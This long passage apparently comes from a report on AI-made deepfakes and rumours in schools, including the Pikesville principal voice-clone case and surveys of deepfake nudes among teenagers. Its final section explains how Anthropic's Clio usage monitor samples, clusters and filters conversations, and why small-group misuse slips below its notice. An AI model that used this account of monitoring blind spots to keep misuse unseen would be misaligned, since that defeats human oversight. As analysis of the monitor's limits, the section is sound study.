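Few classmates are likely to face the longest sentences. Offenders under 14 fall under the state's juvenile code. Prosecutors would have discretion over other minors, a representative of Louisiana's criminal defence lawyers told legislators, according to WBRZ's *House panel advances bill to criminalize deepfake images of minors* (2026). A separate act, Louisiana Legislature's *SB42* (2026), prohibits using AI to create child sexual abuse material. The family's lawyer wanted software companies held liable too, according to Curtis's *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026), but House Bill 119 again exempts online services.

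The possession offence might have helped on 26 August, because police could have sought a warrant for the boy's phone without having to show that he had sent anything. The warnings may help too, since the district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018. But unlike Pennsylvania's new law, House Bill 119 doesn't require a school to report what pupils tell it.

It may also make evidence harder to collect. The possession offence exempts people who received an image without wanting it, but has no explicit exception for saving one to show an adult. Laura Tierney, who helps schools write social media policies, advises pupils to note who is spreading an image and not to download it. That is sensible legal advice, but a pupil who follows it has only her word, and in Thibodaux the girl's word wasn't enough. The photo from the bus backed up her story, but a pupil who took a similar one today could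 be breaking the law.

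## Pikesville High School and the faked recording of its principal

In January 2024, a fake recording seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, insulting Black students and Jews. Pikesville is a public school of about 900 students outside Baltimore, Maryland. Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with a voice-cloning tool. Anybody could play it, whereas in Thibodaux adults doubted the girls because nobody could produce an image. Nearly all the damage at Pikesville was deception harm, since it depended on people believing that Eiswert had said those things.

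### How the recording got out

In December 2023 Eiswert was looking into a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his roommate, a basketball coach. The payment was supposedly for helping with girls' soccer, which the coach hadn't done. Eiswert had also talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. The Baltimore Banner, citing the charging documents, reported that police believed Darien made the recording in retaliation.

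The clip sounds like a man complaining to a colleague in private. He talks about "ungrateful Black kids who can't test their way out of a paper bag" and names staff he says should never have been hired. He says he will "join the other side" if one more Jew in the community complains. One of the people he insults is "DJ", which was Darien's nickname.

On the night of 16 January 2024, three staff members, including Darien, received the clip by email. Another of the three was a teacher whom the voice had also insulted. She told police that she forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", and sent it to news outlets and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. She too was in a dispute with Eiswert and was about to leave the school, according to a report republished by FOP Lodge 4, the county police union. Police had not charged her by the time they arrested Darien.

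The next day, an Instagram account about Baltimore crime with roughly 250,000 followers posted the clip. By 5 p.m., a well-known activist whom Eiswert had once taught had shared it with 900,000 followers on X (Kushner, 2024, *Welcome to Fakesville*). Death threats followed, and that evening police went to guard Eiswert's house.

The harm was confined to a small group only at the start, but much of the damage still took place inside the school after the clip had reached strangers. Angry callers overwhelmed the front desk, so parents struggled to get through about ordinary things. Teachers thought the recording was real and worried that there were hidden microphones in the building, and one person took sensitive phone calls in a car. The school system put Eiswert on leave. He did not return to Pikesville, and in July 2024 he became principal of a middle school elsewhere in the county.

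### What the forensic experts could and couldn't say

Eiswert told police on the first day that he had never said the words. According to CBS News, he suspected AI and named Darien as the likely culprit. Police took 99 days to say publicly that he was right, and longer to find the best evidence.

| When | Evidence | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Eiswert's denial | A suspect and an explanation to check |
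| Within 48 hours, according to his union | An expert analysis that the union gave the school system | Somebody had doctored the clip, possibly with AI |
| March 2024 | Five detection programs run by a university lab | The voice was probably AI-generated |
| By 25 April 2024 | Account records and reports from two academics | Somebody had edited the clip, and Darien's email account had sent it |
| About nine months after police seized Darien's phone | The contents of the phone | Darien had cloned the voice |

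Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, ran the five programs for The Baltimore Banner. Four rated the clip as AI-generated with 99% certainty and the fifth with 74%. Those percentages are the programs' own confidence estimates, so a score of 99% doesn't necessarily mean that only one in a hundred such clips is real. Three of the programs came from Lyu's lab. If those three were trained on similar examples, they may make similar mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than if they were independent. Lyu said such tools are not as good as DNA or fingerprints.

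The police asked two academics for help. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that somebody had manipulated the clip and spliced several recordings together. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content, according to the charging documents. When police arrested Darien in April, their chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

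Grigoras was more careful in court. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, a lawyer's account of the hearing in January 2025, quotes Grigoras's report as saying there were "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools", which seems to contradict the charging documents. Grigoras testified that later editing had covered the small details that might have identified an AI tool, so he could not say whether AI or a person with editing software had produced the speech.

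He was confident that the clip was not an original recording. It had six major breaks in the signal, and the background noise changed across one of them. The voice also spoke for 44 seconds without a breath. By his figures, adults breathe every three to five seconds, so a real speaker would have taken about nine to fifteen breaths in that time. He had recommended that investigators get the original file, but they gave him only links to copies on a website.

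A doctored recording can still contain real words. If somebody had secretly recorded a genuine rant and cut out the pauses, the result might also have had strange breaks and too few breaths. Grigoras thought that building such a long speech by hand would take a vast amount of source material and time. That makes cloning the more likely explanation, but the argument is about effort, and the sound of the clip alone could not show that Eiswert had never said those things. A watermark added by the cloning tool might have settled the question much sooner, if it had survived the editing.

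Ordinary detective work did more to link Darien to the recording. Over two months, detectives used subpoenas to trace the email account to an internet connection registered to his grandmother and a recovery number registered to him. The phone held stronger evidence. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that, according to the facts a prosecutor read out in court, Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. One of his audio files was called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3".

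A forensic scientist who worked on the case told Kushner that it is "impossible to trick the mathematics". This seems much too optimistic, given that the director of the same forensic centre couldn't tell the court whether AI had made the clip. A more careful culprit might have left nothing on a phone, and then the only evidence of whether Eiswert had said the words would have been an edited clip and his denial.

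### Why people believed it

The voice was plausible because it came from a real conversation in Eiswert's office. A secret recording was also plausible, because nearly everybody at a school carries a phone, and Kushner notes that parents and students sometimes record staff to expose bad behaviour.

The recording's words also fit a tension that people at the school already knew about. Most of the school's students are Black, and the year before, 40% of Black students were proficient in tenth-grade English, compared with 80% of white students. To many people, a remark about Black students failing tests would have sounded like something a frustrated white principal might say in private.

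Any listener could hear the racism in the recording, but the staff also recognised the names of people they ate lunch with. We usually treat private details as a sign that something is authentic because an outsider wouldn't know them, but here the culprit was an insider. Private details in a rumour about a small group show that somebody in or near the group was probably involved, not that the rumour is true.

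Existing quarrels helped the recording spread. The teacher who forwarded it had her own grievance against Eiswert, and the voice on it insulted her. Nothing suggests she knew it was fake. She had good reason to be angry if it was real, and someone in that position is unlikely to spend a day checking the audio for signs of fakery such as missing breaths.

People who knew Eiswert personally disagreed about whether the clip was real. Former colleagues told The Baltimore Banner that he would never say such things. Billy Burke, the head of his union, noticed that the clip seemed to be a dialogue but had only one voice and none of the noise of a school. But some of Eiswert's former students were sure it was him, and current students believed it too. People who knew him seem mostly to have judged the clip by whether it fit the opinion they already had of him.

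The recording also hurt Kathryn Albert, an assistant principal whose voice wasn't in it. The speaker says, "Kathy, I'm done," and people decided that "Kathy" was Albert. According to the lawsuit she filed in June 2026, which The Baltimore Banner describes, people called for her to resign and threatened her online, and she began seeing a therapist and put security cameras around her home. She also says the top search results for her name are about the clip.

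### What a monitor would have seen

The company behind the cloning website received a recording of two people talking in an office and the material for a short speech. A classifier for hateful language might well have flagged the speech for insulting Black students and Jews, but it would have identified them as the victims rather than Eiswert. The same lines could appear in a play about a racist principal or in a training course for teachers. They were abuse of Eiswert because he was a real person who hadn't said them, which no one could tell from the words alone.

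A faked recording could do this harm without hateful language. If Darien had made the voice call a certain colleague lazy and the parents idiots, Eiswert could also have lost his position, in a school where everybody knows the colleague. A filter would have had almost nothing to flag.

Checking that the owner of the voice agrees would work better. A company could require that person to read a new sentence aloud before it clones their voice, and then Darien would have needed Eiswert's help. This would be a small burden for people who clone their own voices, but it would prevent families from recreating the voice of a relative who can no longer speak. Companies might have to make exceptions, which some people would abuse. In 2024 at least one company was much less strict. Kushner paid $11, uploaded samples of his own voice that he had found online, and within minutes could make it say anything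 he typed.

Population-scale monitoring of the cloning service would have shown one subscriber cloning one voice, well below any likely aggregation threshold. On social media, the clip went viral and was large enough to notice, but its popularity didn't show that it was fake, because people would have shared a real recording too. To act on the clip as a fake, Instagram or X would have had to know that it was fabricated, which took the police three months to establish.

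After the arrest, the platforms no longer had that excuse, and they could have looked for copies and labelled or removed them. In August 2024, many of the original posts demanding that Eiswert lose his job were still online, including the one from an account with 900,000 followers.

### What the courts decided, and what the school system could have said

On 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a charge of disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail out of a possible six. He is now serving 20 years in a separate federal case for sexually exploiting boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). The school charge is an odd fit because it punishes the disruption to the school rather than what Darien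 did to Eiswert. Before the arrest, a criminal law specialist at the American Bar Association had told The Baltimore Banner that she couldn't think of any charge a prosecutor could bring.

In January 2025, Eiswert sued the school system, Darien and two teachers who had shared the clip, according to WMAR, a Baltimore television station. He settled that October on undisclosed terms, The Baltimore Banner reported. No court has therefore ruled on his main complaint against the school system, that it refused to correct the record. Albert makes the same complaint in her case, which Berman lists as still pending.

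The school system can reasonably defend putting him on leave. If the recording had been real, Black and Jewish students would have had a principal who despised them. The early expert analysis came from his own union. It found that somebody had put the clip together deceptively, but according to the lawsuit, as quoted by K-12 Dive, it called the clip only "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". Some of the remarks could therefore still have been real. The superintendent has also said that officials asked people not to rush to judgement.

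The school system's public statements are harder to defend. In January the superintendent called the comments "highly offensive and inappropriate statements", which many people would take to mean that Eiswert had made them. Without vouching for him, she could have said that he denied making them, that an expert had found signs of fabrication, and that the police had not reached a conclusion. If the union's account is right, all of this was true within 48 hours.

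Even an early statement would probably not have undone all the damage. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, about half of the viewers who knew that a video was fake still relied on it. The judge who sentenced Darien said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently.

### Fakes of other teachers

Most fakes of teachers get much less attention than this one. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* covers a 2026 poll in England in which 12% of secondary teachers and 2% of primary teachers said pupils at their school had targeted a member of staff.

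American figures from 2024 look similar. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, in which 29% of teachers knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. Of those teachers, 43% said it showed a member of staff and 58% said it showed a student, so about one in eight of all the teachers surveyed knew of a case involving staff. Neither survey measures how many teachers are victims, since many colleagues may have heard about the same picture.

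A school may also handle these cases badly because staff are among the victims. 404 Media had earlier obtained police reports about a high school where students made fake nudes of about seven classmates. The school assigned its internal investigation to a staff member who was herself a victim of AI-made nudes. That was unfair to her, and anybody in her position would have found it hard to be impartial.

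Other fakes of teachers are not sexual. Thomas Michael, who works on child protection at a school in the West Midlands of England, told Schools Week about an anonymous TikTok account that posted AI-generated memes. Pupils apparently sent in requests. When teachers found the account, it disappeared and came back under a new name. One video showed Michael at a wedding, throwing a bouquet that no woman caught. The caption suggested he was talking to Year 12 girls, who are 16 or 17.

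A classifier given only the images would have no grounds to flag a video of a man throwing flowers. The caption turns it into a hint that a teacher is interested in his pupils, though even the caption might seem harmless to somebody who didn't know the man was a teacher. Everyone at the school knew, and such a rumour can end a teacher's career. Some of his colleagues weren't bothered by the videos, but others were upset, and Michael said the worst part was not knowing who had made them. NAHT, a union for school leaders, voted in 2025 to ask for a law against making and sharing such images.

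Students can also make fakes similar to the Pikesville recording. Kushner describes how a group of high school students in Carmel, New York, made fake videos of a middle school principal. In one, he appears to use racist slurs and say that he is bringing a machine gun to school. Besides damaging his reputation, a video like that could make parents fear a shooting. The district told parents that it would deal with the students under its code of conduct. A police captain said that the students "had no idea where it was going to go", which is much more plausible for teenagers than for Darien.

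### Rumours about other pupils

Documented cases of pupils using non-sexual AI content against each other are much harder to find. Jiao and colleagues found no defamation or impersonation among their incidents, and all the cases described above have adult victims. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because a twelve-year-old whose classmates have made a mocking video of him may not tell anybody. A principal, by contrast, has a union, a lawyer and a public position, and a faked threat from him brings in the police.

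Surveys of school staff don't fill the gap. Education Week (2024) asked more than 1,100 American educators about deepfakes in general. Of these, 67% believed a deepfake had misled their students, but only 9% said they had been misled themselves. Students may be easier to fool, but the 9% is probably too low because people who still believe a fake can't report that it fooled them. The 67% reflects educators' guesses about their students, and it includes fakes of politicians and celebrities. More than half of the educators said their training on deepfakes was poor or that they had received none. Banerji (2026) reports in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that a survey by the same research centre two years later still found many educators poorly informed about the risk.

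There is even less evidence about text rumours written with chatbots. The English poll and the Center for Democracy and Technology's figures are about images and videos. A pupil who reads a nasty message in a group chat usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the victim has little reason to care. AI may not add much here, since children have always invented rumours without it. It could matter more if somebody used it to imitate the way a particular girl writes and passed off the result as a leaked conversation. That is plausible, but there is no good evidence on how often it happens.

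Such a fake would be very hard to disprove. The company that runs the chatbot would see a request for a conversation in which one girl admits to stealing from another, which could easily be homework for a creative writing class. The school would see a screenshot, which has no missing breaths or changes in background noise for an expert to find. The girl could show that the message wasn't on her phone, but her classmates could say she had deleted it.

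## How many cases surveys find and how many become public

We know about Lancaster, Thibodaux and Pikesville because of police, courts and reporters, but most cases never reach any of them. We can estimate how many there are by collecting the cases that become public or by asking young people what has happened to them, but the two methods produce very different numbers.

### The cases that become public

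Indicator, a publication about online deception, launched a map with the magazine WIRED of school cases in which somebody used AI to "undress" girls or young women. At launch, the map covered 88 incidents in 28 countries, with more than 640 child victims. That is about seven victims per incident, but the real average must be higher because many of the news articles behind the map don't include a victim count. Police identified 60 victims in the Lancaster case alone.

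The dataset by Jiao and colleagues covers far more than schools. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 come from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest come from two smaller public databases. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. An incident qualified if AI played a material part in it, at least one person affected was under 18, and the report had enough detail to code. The dataset therefore includes the suicide of a teenage chatbot user and a case in which a weapons detector misidentified a student's bag of chips as a gun.

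The largest group, with 475 incidents, is harm to a child's dignity or to how others see the child. It contains the 316 incidents of sexualisation and another 131 of sexual exploitation, in which somebody distributed or sold sexual material depicting minors. The sexualisation code covers sexual depictions of minors whoever made them, so not all 316 incidents involve pupils targeting classmates. Psychological harm is the second-largest group, with 409 incidents.

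Two researchers coded the incidents separately and then settled their disagreements. Jiao and colleagues measured how well the two had agreed beforehand on a random sample of 150 incidents, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. By the usual convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The 0.73 applies to broad categories such as psychological harm, so it doesn't show how well the two agreed on finer codes such as sexualisation or defamation.

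### Why no incident counts as defamation

The dataset's zeros for defamation and impersonation are probably largely due to the coding. If pupils share a fake nude of a girl with a false story that she posed for it, the coder picks sexualisation as the single code for the harm to her, and the false story isn't counted. The lack of any incidents under "dehumanization / objectification" shows this more clearly, because making a fake nude of a child plainly treats her as an object.

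Each incident also got one code for harm beyond the individual child. Here, 105 incidents were coded as reputational harm, but again none as defamation. Press reports' bias towards cases with a legal aspect may explain much of what remains.

*In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reports on a Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) survey of American students and teachers about the 2023–24 school year. Of the high school students, 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and 18% had heard of a fake that was offensive or damaging but not sexual, such as one in which a person seems to make racist remarks. Some of these fakes were probably of teachers, as at Pikesville, and the survey didn't measure how much harm they did. Still, non-sexual fakes seem to be about as common in schools as sexual ones, yet the public record contains hardly any of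 them.

Among teachers, 29% had heard of a deepfake of any kind, but only 11% had heard of a sexual one. Of that 11%, 43% said it showed a member of staff, so about one teacher in twenty knew of a sexual deepfake of a colleague. Applying the 43% to the full 29% would overstate this as one in eight.

### What the surveys ask

A survey can ask young people whether they have been victims, know of a case, or have made such an image. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, asked about all three, according to Banerji's *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets* (2025). For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) asked Australian teenagers about their own experiences and their friends'. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates the number of victims in 11 countries from a study with INTERPOL and ECPAT,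 a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. Common Sense Media's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* counts teens who have made one together with those who know somebody who has. The CDT survey's sample sizes come from *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (CDT, 2024).

| Survey | Who answered | Question and period | What it measures | Result |
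|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, summer 2024 (Laird and colleagues) | 1,316 US high school students and 1,006 teachers | Had they heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past school year? | Knowing of a case | 15% of students, 11% of teachers |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 (Banerji) | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | Did they personally know a target of deepfake nudes? | Knowing a victim | 1 in 8 |
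| The same | The same | Had they been a target themselves? | Being a victim | 1 in 17 |
| The same | The same | Had they made deepfake nudes of somebody else? | Making an image | 2% |
| Cubitt and colleagues, March–April 2026 | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 | Had anyone shared sexual images of them without consent before they were 18, and did it involve AI? | Being a victim | 6.4%, of whom 26% said it involved AI |
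| UNICEF, published February 2026 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Had somebody turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year? | Being a victim | Up to 1 in 25, depending on the country |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Had they made AI sexual content, or did they know somebody who had? | Making an image or knowing a maker | Nearly 1 in 5 |

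Laird and colleagues calculate that 15% of students in America's public high schools is about 2.3 million people. That figure counts students who had heard of a case, and the number of victims could be far smaller. If 300 students in a school of 1,000 hear about one fake nude, 30% of the school knows of a case but only 0.1% is a victim.

Surveys of educators measure the number of victims even less directly. In 2024, more than half of educators surveyed by Education Week worried that students would make deepfakes of classmates or staff. A newer survey by its research centre, which Banerji covered in November 2026, is about how well educators understand the risk. Teachers may worry without having seen a case, or be calm only because nobody has mentioned one to them.

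### Why the victim rates differ

In the Australian survey, 26% of 6.4% is about 1.7% of all respondents, or roughly 30 people, while Thorn's figure of one in seventeen is almost 6%. The two surveys asked different questions. Cubitt and colleagues first asked respondents whether anybody had shared sexual images of them without consent, and asked only those who said yes, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?" A girl who knew that a boy had made a fake nude of her, but not that he had shared it, could truthfully answer no to the first question. Anyone who didn't know whether AI was involved also counted as a no, so 1.7% is probably too low.

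In a George Mason University study of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, more than a third said that somebody had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent, according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*. This is so far above every other result that it seems more likely to reflect an unusual sample or question than the true rate. It shouldn't carry much weight until somebody gets a similar result in a different sample.

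Small errors matter a lot when a survey measures something rare. Suppose 2% of teenagers are really victims, and 1% of the others tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke. The survey will then report about 3%, one and a half times the true rate. Classifiers have the same problem when the base rate is low. Shame can lower the reported rate, since some victims won't admit what happened even in an anonymous survey.

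Survey figures also depend on what else a question includes. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* reports that nearly half of teenagers had had at least one sexual interaction online. Because this covers deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and the sharing of real nudes, some of it consensual, the figure is not a rate of deepfake abuse.

Boys may be missing from the public cases in larger numbers than girls. Victims in press reports are nearly always girls, but among Australians who had sexual images of them shared without consent, 37.5% of the boys said that AI was involved, compared with 19.7% of the girls. More girls had had images shared, so the overall rates of AI-involved sharing are about equal, at 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls. These figures rest on fewer than twenty boys and fewer than twenty girls, so the difference between them means little. Some of the boys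 may also have been victims of strangers demanding money, which isn't small-group harm.

Victims are also unevenly spread. UNICEF describes one in 25 as equivalent to one child in a typical classroom, but at Lancaster 48 of the victims were students at one small school. Cubitt and colleagues found that about 30% of teenagers who had a friend with an AI-related experience had also had one. The margin of error is wide, from 16% to 44%, but a school that learns of one victim should still look for others among her friends.

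### From 1.2 million to 640

UNICEF's estimate for the 11 countries is at least 1.2 million children in one year. This total is an extrapolation, although UNICEF writes that these children "disclosed" what had happened. The researchers surveyed roughly 11,000 children, worked out a rate for each country and applied it to the number of children there who use the internet. The estimate is roughly 1,900 times the 640 children on the Indicator map.

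UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from the same research project, gives a figure of over 1.1 million in nine countries. With that figure, the ratio would be about 1,700 to one.

Either ratio is only a rough indication, because the two counts cover different things:

- **Countries.** The map covers 28 countries. The nine in the later UNICEF report include Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia, but not the United States, so a case like Lancaster could be on the map and could not be in that survey.
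- **Period.** The survey covers one year. The map collects known cases without such a limit, which makes the ratio look smaller than it would for a single year.
- **Definition.** The map includes only cases connected with schools, while the survey counts a child whoever made the image, including a stranger. This makes the ratio look larger.
- **Missing victims.** The map has no number of victims for many of its incidents, which also makes the ratio look larger.

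We can check how much the last two matter. UNICEF Innocenti found that other children were responsible for just over a quarter of cases across all the kinds of online sexual abuse it studied. If the same is true of deepfakes, about 300,000 of the 1.2 million were victims of another child. If every incident on the map also had 60 victims, as Lancaster did, the map would represent 5,280 children, and the ratio would fall to about 57 to one. Sixty is surely too many, so although the ratio of 1,900 to one could be off by a factor of thirty or more, the public cases would still be under 2% of the total.

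A third kind of count comes from Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline, which children in the UK can use to report nude or sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 397 reports in 2025 of images that the children believed somebody had faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These 817 reports, from one country in eighteen months, outnumber the children on a map of 28 countries. One child may have made several reports, and the rise may be partly because more children have heard of the service. But the reports come from children who looked for help and found the service, and few of their cases are likely to have appeared in a newspaper.

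### Why victims don't tell adults

Part of the gap arises before any reporter could hear of a case. UNICEF Innocenti surveyed about 21,000 children in 21 countries about online sexual abuse of all kinds. The children had told nobody in 41% of cases, and fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. If deepfakes are similar, underreporting to these services alone would reduce the count by a factor of at least a hundred. To account for the full factor of 1,900, the press would have to cover about one in nineteen of the cases that reach these services. This calculation is simplified, because teachers and parents can also take a case to the press.

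Children who did tell somebody mostly chose a friend (23% of cases), a sibling (11%) or their mother or another female caregiver (11%). The children who told no one gave these reasons most often:

| Reason for telling no one | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't know where to go or whom to tell | 25% |
| Felt embarrassed or ashamed | 18% |
| Didn't think it was serious enough to report | 13% |
| Worried about getting into trouble | 7% |
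| Didn't care enough about it | 7% |

The most common reason is the easiest to fix, because a school can tell its pupils whom to go to, while shame is harder to address. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity behind Childline, says in the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* that children who call about fake images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn.

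Young people who worry about getting into trouble if they report abuse are often worried about losing their phones. A young woman in the Dominican Republic told UNICEF Innocenti's researchers that she had kept quiet about abuse because her parents would have taken away her internet access. Parents who do this usually mean to protect their child, but a teenager who expects it has a good reason not to tell them. Losing access may also cut her off from friends who would have supported her.

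In Thorn's survey of 1,200 people, about 70 (one in seventeen) had been targeted with a deepfake. Of those, 16% did not seek support because they feared shame, blamed themselves or thought nobody would believe them. That is only about eleven people, but their fear of not being believed is reasonable given what happened to the girls in Thibodaux who went to the counsellor.

More than half of the people in Thorn's survey who sought support went to a parent, teacher or other adult. That is more encouraging than the UNICEF figures. Thorn asked specifically about deepfakes, and victims may find it easier to tell an adult about a picture somebody else faked than about a real one they sent.

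Many teenagers now turn to chatbots for help after online sexual abuse. Among the 188 Australian victims who had told somebody or something about any kind of online sexual abuse, 19% had told an AI chatbot, while 13% had told an authority such as a teacher, the police or a reporting line. Cubitt and colleagues give the share of all victims who had told no human as 35% in one place and more than 40% in another. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that American children who had had a sexual interaction online were twice as likely to ask a chatbot for help as those who had been bullied online.

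A chatbot may give a frightened fourteen-year-old good advice, and late at night it may be the only thing she is willing to tell. But telling a chatbot doesn't alert a teacher or get the boy's phone taken away. The AI company has a record of the conversation, although if it read such conversations and called the school, it would lose the trust that led her to confide in the chatbot.

Adults could also raise the subject first. In the survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, two-thirds of the teenagers worried that someone might depict them in AI sexual content, but only 20% had discussed the issue with a trusted adult. Teachers may also hear too little to know when to ask. Only 34% of the students in the CDT survey agreed that their school was good at catching people who share sexual deepfakes, and one in ten of those who had heard of a case said the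 school never caught the person who shared the deepfake.

### Images that the maker never shares

Some victims can't tell anyone about a deepfake nude because they don't know it exists. In Thorn's survey, 27% of the people who had made deepfake nudes said they had kept the images to themselves. More than half said they had shared them with friends or people at school, which fits the pattern of small-group harm. Only 2% of the 1,200 respondents, or about 24 people, had made such images, so the 27% is six or seven people, and the true share could easily be half or double that.

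The answers may also be untrue. Making such an image is a crime in many places, so some makers won't admit to it even anonymously, and those who do may falsely say that nobody else saw the result. Some makers see nothing wrong with it. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that nearly a quarter of the teenagers who had come across AI sexual content thought fake nudes were less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

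If Thorn's figure is even roughly right, every survey of victims misses a substantial group. If a classmate keeps a fake nude of a girl on his laptop and she doesn't know about it, she will tell a researcher that nothing has happened to her, though on Benn's view he has already wronged her. If a friend later borrows the laptop and finds the image, she may learn of it and be counted in the next survey, even though the classmate has done nothing more.

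## Clio, a system that looks for patterns across many users

If nobody at a school speaks up, the only other record of the abuse may be on the servers of the company whose AI tool the pupils used. No company can have staff read every conversation. People send Claude, Anthropic's AI model, millions of messages a day, and many are private. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a population-scale monitoring system it made public in December 2024. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only what many of them have in common.

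Clio analyses chatbot conversations, so the small-group harm in its data would mostly be written, such as a mocking song or an invented confession. A company could apply the same design to requests for images.

### How Clio sorts conversations

A run usually starts with a random sample of conversations. Claude summarises each one in at most two sentences, for example by stating what the user wanted overall. It can also record other attributes, such as the language or the number of turns.

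A smaller program then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. There can be many thousands of clusters, and Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because anyone who knew it could tell how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

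Next, Claude names and briefly describes each cluster, using 50 summaries picked at random from the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. Claude is told to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. Finally, Claude sorts the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to narrower ones such as "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

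Clio was fairly accurate even with 2024 models. Staff checked 200 summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. Anthropic also ran Clio on about 19,500 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right broad topic. For a second invented set, about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not the main reason such a system would miss a bullied pupil.

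### What Clio hides from analysts

*Clio* describes four layers of privacy protection:

1. Claude leaves private information out of each summary, including all names of people and places.
2. Clio discards any cluster that has too few accounts or too few conversations. This is its aggregation threshold.
3. Claude leaves private information out again when it describes a cluster.
4. Claude checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

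Anthropic counts information as private even if it only identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. The final check scores descriptions from 1 to 5, and a description that could identify a particular school gets a 2, which fails. To pass, a description must be broad enough to fit at least a few thousand people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text failed this standard, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

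Without these rules, an analyst might learn that three people in a named village had asked about abortion. The rules also protect victims who ask a chatbot for help. But Clio is designed to hide groups about the size of a school class, and it removes the details that would show an analyst that several conversations concern the same class. *Clio* acknowledges that the system's privacy measures limit how much detail anyone can get from it.

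### The version that safety staff use

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the aggregation threshold and the final privacy check, so a cluster of three accounts can stay visible. The threshold therefore does not explain why Clio misses small-group harm. Authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, calls this "a different version of Clio".

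The cases that Anthropic published from these runs are nevertheless all large:

- **Spam.** Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated operation.
- **Explicit role-play.** Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexual role-play from Claude.
- **Resale.** Several accounts with a large amount of traffic turned out to be selling access to Claude without permission.

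In each case staff investigated the accounts before removing them, because Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's clusters. Sexually explicit content is against Anthropic's rules, but the company generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed those in the role-play case because the accounts were coordinated.

*Clio* lists rare behaviour among the system's fundamental limitations. Because the system finds patterns across many conversations, it is "not useful" for cases such as a single example of extreme misuse. Dropping the minimum cluster size doesn't change this. Staff may then look at a small cluster, but the conversations still have to be sampled and grouped into a cluster of their own.

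### Three pupils and twelve conversations

Suppose three pupils spend a week using a chatbot to mock a boy in their class who stammers. Each has four conversations with it. Between them they ask for five comic songs about his stammer, four invented chats in which he confesses to something embarrassing, and three fake school announcements. The company then analyses a random sample of one million conversations from that week.

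Whether the sample includes the pupils depends on how busy the service is:

| Conversations that week | Share in the sample | Expected number of the twelve in the sample | Chance that it contains none of them | Chance that it includes all three pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 0.12 | 89% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10% | 1.2 | 28% | 4% |
| 2 million | 50% | 6 | 0.02% | 82% |
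| 1 million | 100% | 12 | 0% | 100% |

On the busiest service, the sample will probably include none of the pupils' conversations. If it includes any, it will almost certainly include only one, which isn't enough to form a pattern. Short conversations can be even less likely to be included, because in some runs Anthropic samples Claude's replies instead of whole conversations. A pupil's brief request for a song is then less likely to be sampled than a long exchange.

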